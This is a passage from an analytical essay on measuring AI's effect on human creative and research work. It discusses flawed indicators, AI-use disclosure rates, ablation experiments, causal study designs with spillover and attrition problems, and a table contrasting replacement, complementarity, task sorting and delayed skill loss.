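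Dating AI adoption from a person's first flagged paper adds another error. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of papers, someone who posts one paper in a month has a 5% chance of being flagged that month, and someone who posts three has a 14% chance. The recorded adoption date therefore tends to fall in a month when the person posted more papers. Fourie describes a test by Renault and colleagues in which flags unrelated to AI still produced an apparent rise in output.

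Patent counts can show whether inventions are increasing, but they are almost no help in measuring the human share of the work. American and British courts have ruled that only a person can be an inventor, so patents in those countries name people however much AI contributed.

Sales and listening figures from shops, streaming services and royalty societies measure whether human work still finds an audience, which affects its makers' pay and recognition. They don't measure how many people are making it, and they depend on somebody knowing which works are human. Buyers often can't tell. Americans identified images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, where guessing would score 50% (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*). Surveys that ask people how much AI art they see are therefore of little use without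 labels or records from the makers.

The average price of human work can rise simply because the low-paid jobs have gone, so a higher average isn't reliable evidence that people value the work more. An illustrator with five commissions at $50 and five at $200 averages $125 per commission. If clients give all the $50 jobs to a machine, her average rises to $200 while her income falls from $1,250 to $1,000. A better test would track the price of the same kind of job, with the same brief and deadline, and count the jobs that disappear. Freelance marketplaces have the records needed for this but rarely publish them.

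### Taking joint work apart

All these indicators are hard to apply to work that people and machines do together. The easiest remedy is to ask authors how they used AI. Fourie divides scholarly writing into seven tasks, including putting a vague idea into words, generating alternatives, revising and deciding what the evidence supports, and argues that authors should disclose which tasks they delegated. Fourie also names four AI tools and says they helped with the paper's literature mapping, mathematical derivation, drafting and revision.

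Few authors disclose their use of AI. In a study of 5,114 journals by He and Bu, about 70% had a policy on AI by early 2025, usually one that required disclosure. He and Bu also examined the full text of roughly 75,000 papers published since 2023, and about 0.1% disclosed any use of AI in writing. There was one disclosure for every 40 or so papers that showed statistical signs of such use. Fourie concedes that readers can't check a disclosure, and calls the one in Fourie's own paper "a promise, not a proof". Disclosures may still be useful for comparing how much AI is used for different tasks in fields where authors report it honestly, but they would badly underestimate AI's total role.

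Version histories are harder to fake. A shared document or code repository records who changed what and when, so a researcher can see whether a person wrote down the main claim before the AI produced a draft. The history might show where the decisive idea came from if it is read alongside the author's conversations with the AI. The history alone can mislead, because someone can read an idea in a chat window and type it out by hand. Authors would also have to agree to let researchers read their abandoned drafts.

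Experiments can measure what people and AI each add by removing one at a time. If people alone solve 30 of 100 problems, AI alone solves 50 and the two together solve 70, then removing the people loses 20 solutions and removing the AI loses 40. These losses total 60, less than the 70 solved together, because people and AI can each solve some of the same problems alone. If the two together solved 90 instead, removing the people would lose 40 solutions and removing the AI would lose 60, for a total of more than 90. People and AI could solve at most 80 problems by working separately, so solving 90 together would be good evidence of complementarity.

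Such a test works only for a fixed list of problems. People get no credit for coming up with the problems, which is the larger contribution in much of science and art. The test may also be unfair to someone who has organised her work around AI and loses access to it for a day.

### Fourie's predictions about writing

The same approach can test what happens to a person over time. Fourie makes five predictions about writing with AI and acknowledges that some have little evidence.

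Two predictions concern the individual author. If she uses generated text instead of practising putting problems into words herself, her assisted work should improve while her ability to work unaided declines. Experiments in schools, such as the Turkish study of mathematics practice, support this first prediction, but nobody has tested it on scholars. The second is that an author who reads a generated draft before she has settled her own argument should drift towards the draft's framing and stop revising too soon.

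"Too soon" needs a definition, because a good free draft is a sensible reason to stop early. In Fourie's model, a patient author tries another version when the expected improvement is worth more than the effort. An impatient one discounts later benefits by a factor β, so she continues only if

β × expected improvement > effort

With β at 0.7, an author will work another hour only if she expects the improvement to be worth more than 1.43 hours of work. If the improvement would be worth only 1.2 hours, she stops, although by her own considered standard she should go on. Researchers could test this by asking authors in advance how many versions they want to try, then counting how many they try once they have a finished draft in front of them.

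Fourie also describes a test that could refute these two predictions. One group of writers would receive a generated draft first, and another would get help only after their own attempt. If the first group later did as well as the second without AI, and didn't converge more on the draft's framing, the harm would be small. If writing one's own account first gives no protection, the advice to do so should be dropped.

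The first of the other three predictions is that easier drafting will improve the arguments authors finally choose, most of all for those writing in a second language. The preprint studies fit the larger gain for second-language writers, but they count papers and don't measure the quality of arguments. The second is that good prose will become a weaker sign of good research. Experiments on hiring and investment support this, since giving applicants ChatGPT made evaluators 4% to 9% less accurate at picking the stronger ones. However, it made evaluators more accurate about applicants from non-English-speaking countries, whose English had been hiding their quality. The third is that if many authors start from similar drafts, a field will study fewer distinct questions even as each author produces more. Evidence against this would be a field where AI use rose quickly and the range of questions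 kept widening, relative to similar fields.

### Designs that could identify the cause

To show that AI caused a fall in human work, researchers need a comparison group that AI affected less. Each way of finding such a group has its own weakness.

With **staggered access**, a university might give an AI research tool to half of its departments this year and the rest next year, using the departments still waiting as the comparison group. The main risk is that researchers in the waiting departments buy their own subscriptions. If 90% of people with access use AI and 60% of those without it do too, an effect of one extra paper per user will appear as a difference of only 0.3 papers per person between the groups. Departments that got the tool early are also a poor comparison for those that got it later. If the tool adds one paper in its first year of use and another in its second, both groups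 gain one paper in the second year of the rollout, and comparing those gains would wrongly suggest that the tool has no effect.

**Restrictions.** Researchers can compare journals and art sites that limit AI with similar ones that don't. He and Bu found that AI-assisted writing grew about equally fast in journals with and without a policy. The policies were weak, which may be why authors ignored them, so the result can't show how authors would write under an enforced ban. On a site that does enforce a ban, a rise in human work may come from artists who moved there from other sites, so researchers have to follow the artists rather than the site.

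One test would compare fields that AI reached at different dates. AI transformed parts of mathematics in 2026, while fields that depend on animals or excavations have changed less and could serve as the comparison. But research budgets also change from field to field, and researchers move between fields. If a mathematician retrains as an archaeologist, mathematics loses one researcher and archaeology gains one, so the gap between the fields widens by two although nobody has left research.

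Random assignment lets chance decide who gets access to AI, so the people without it start out as a fair comparison group. But the results can mislead if one group's access affects the other group, a problem called spillover. Imagine 100 illustrators who share 1,000 commissions equally. A researcher gives a random half of them an image generator, and they win 14 commissions each while the others win six. The researcher would measure a gain of eight commissions per artist, even though the total hasn't changed and all the illustrators would be back to ten each if everyone had the generator.

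The remedy is to randomise whole markets. A researcher could give the generator to no illustrators in some cities, a fifth of them in others and four fifths in the rest. If the illustrators without it do worse where more of their rivals have it, the difference measures the spillover. This method works better for products sold locally, such as wedding invitations, than for digital art, which is sold worldwide.

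AI companies could run cleaner experiments than anyone else because they control both staff and computing. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams random amounts of each, though they admit this would be expensive. A cheaper substitute is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Answers of 10%, 10% and 100% would suggest that people and computing are strong complements. But managers' guesses could be wrong, and a company that sells AI has an interest in the answer.

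**Long panels of individuals** follow the same people for ten years or more, so researchers can compare them with their own past and with earlier cohorts at the same age. People who quit their field may also drop out of the study, which would hide the decline. If 20 of 100 authors stop writing and the other 80 go from 2 books a year to 2.2, average output among those who remain rises by 10% while the total falls by 12%. The study therefore has to count those who quit as producing nothing and keep asking what they do instead. It should also begin with people who haven't yet chosen a career, so that it includes those whom AI deters.

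None of these designs can now show what would have happened without AI. An artist who refuses to use AI still competes with art made with it, and a chemist who never uses it still reads papers written with it and waits longer for reviews from overworked referees. The most informative study would probably randomize access to AI across whole research communities, follow the same people for many years, and test how well they all work without AI every year or two. It would cost far more than analysing another few million abstracts, and its most important results would arrive in the 2030s.

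### What each explanation predicts

Four explanations are worth testing against each other: machines replace people, machines make people more valuable, people move to new tasks, or the damage comes later because too few people learn the work. Total pay and hours can distinguish the first two, but the labour share alone can't, because it can fall in both cases.

Replacement and delayed loss both predict fewer newcomers, so the pay of established experts is a better test of which is happening. Their pay should fall if machines can do their work and rise if the profession is running out of people who can. Delayed loss also looks much like complementarity for the first few years, because experts produce more and earn well in both cases. During that time, the number of newcomers and their skill without AI distinguish the two.

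The years in the table are counted from the date when AI could first do much of a field's ordinary work. Illustration reached that point in about 2022, so its five-year results are due in 2027. Mathematics reached it around 2026, so its ten-year results aren't due until 2036. Each entry describes a change relative to less exposed fields.

| Explanation | After two years | After five years | After ten years | What would count against it |
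|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Less pay and fewer hours per project; hiring slows | Total hours, experts' pay and entry all fall | Few people earn a living from the work, except where buyers want a person | Total hours and pay rise for five years while AI keeps improving |
| Complementarity | Output and pay per hour rise | More people enter; total hours rise, even if the labour share falls | Hours and pay stay high as AI improves | Pay and entry fall most where people use AI most |
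| Sorting into new tasks | Hours shift from solving and drafting to choosing and checking; the total barely changes | New jobs and courses appear; people who switched earn about as much as before | Total hours are close to normal, on different work | Displaced people leave the field, or AI takes over the new tasks as fast as they appear |
| Delayed loss through training | Output and experts' pay hold up; entry and newcomers' unaided skill fall | Mid-career people become scarce and their pay rises | Experts retire without successors; errors rise or output falls where AI needs checking | Newcomers work as well unaided as earlier cohorts did and enter in similar numbers, or AI no longer needs expert checking |
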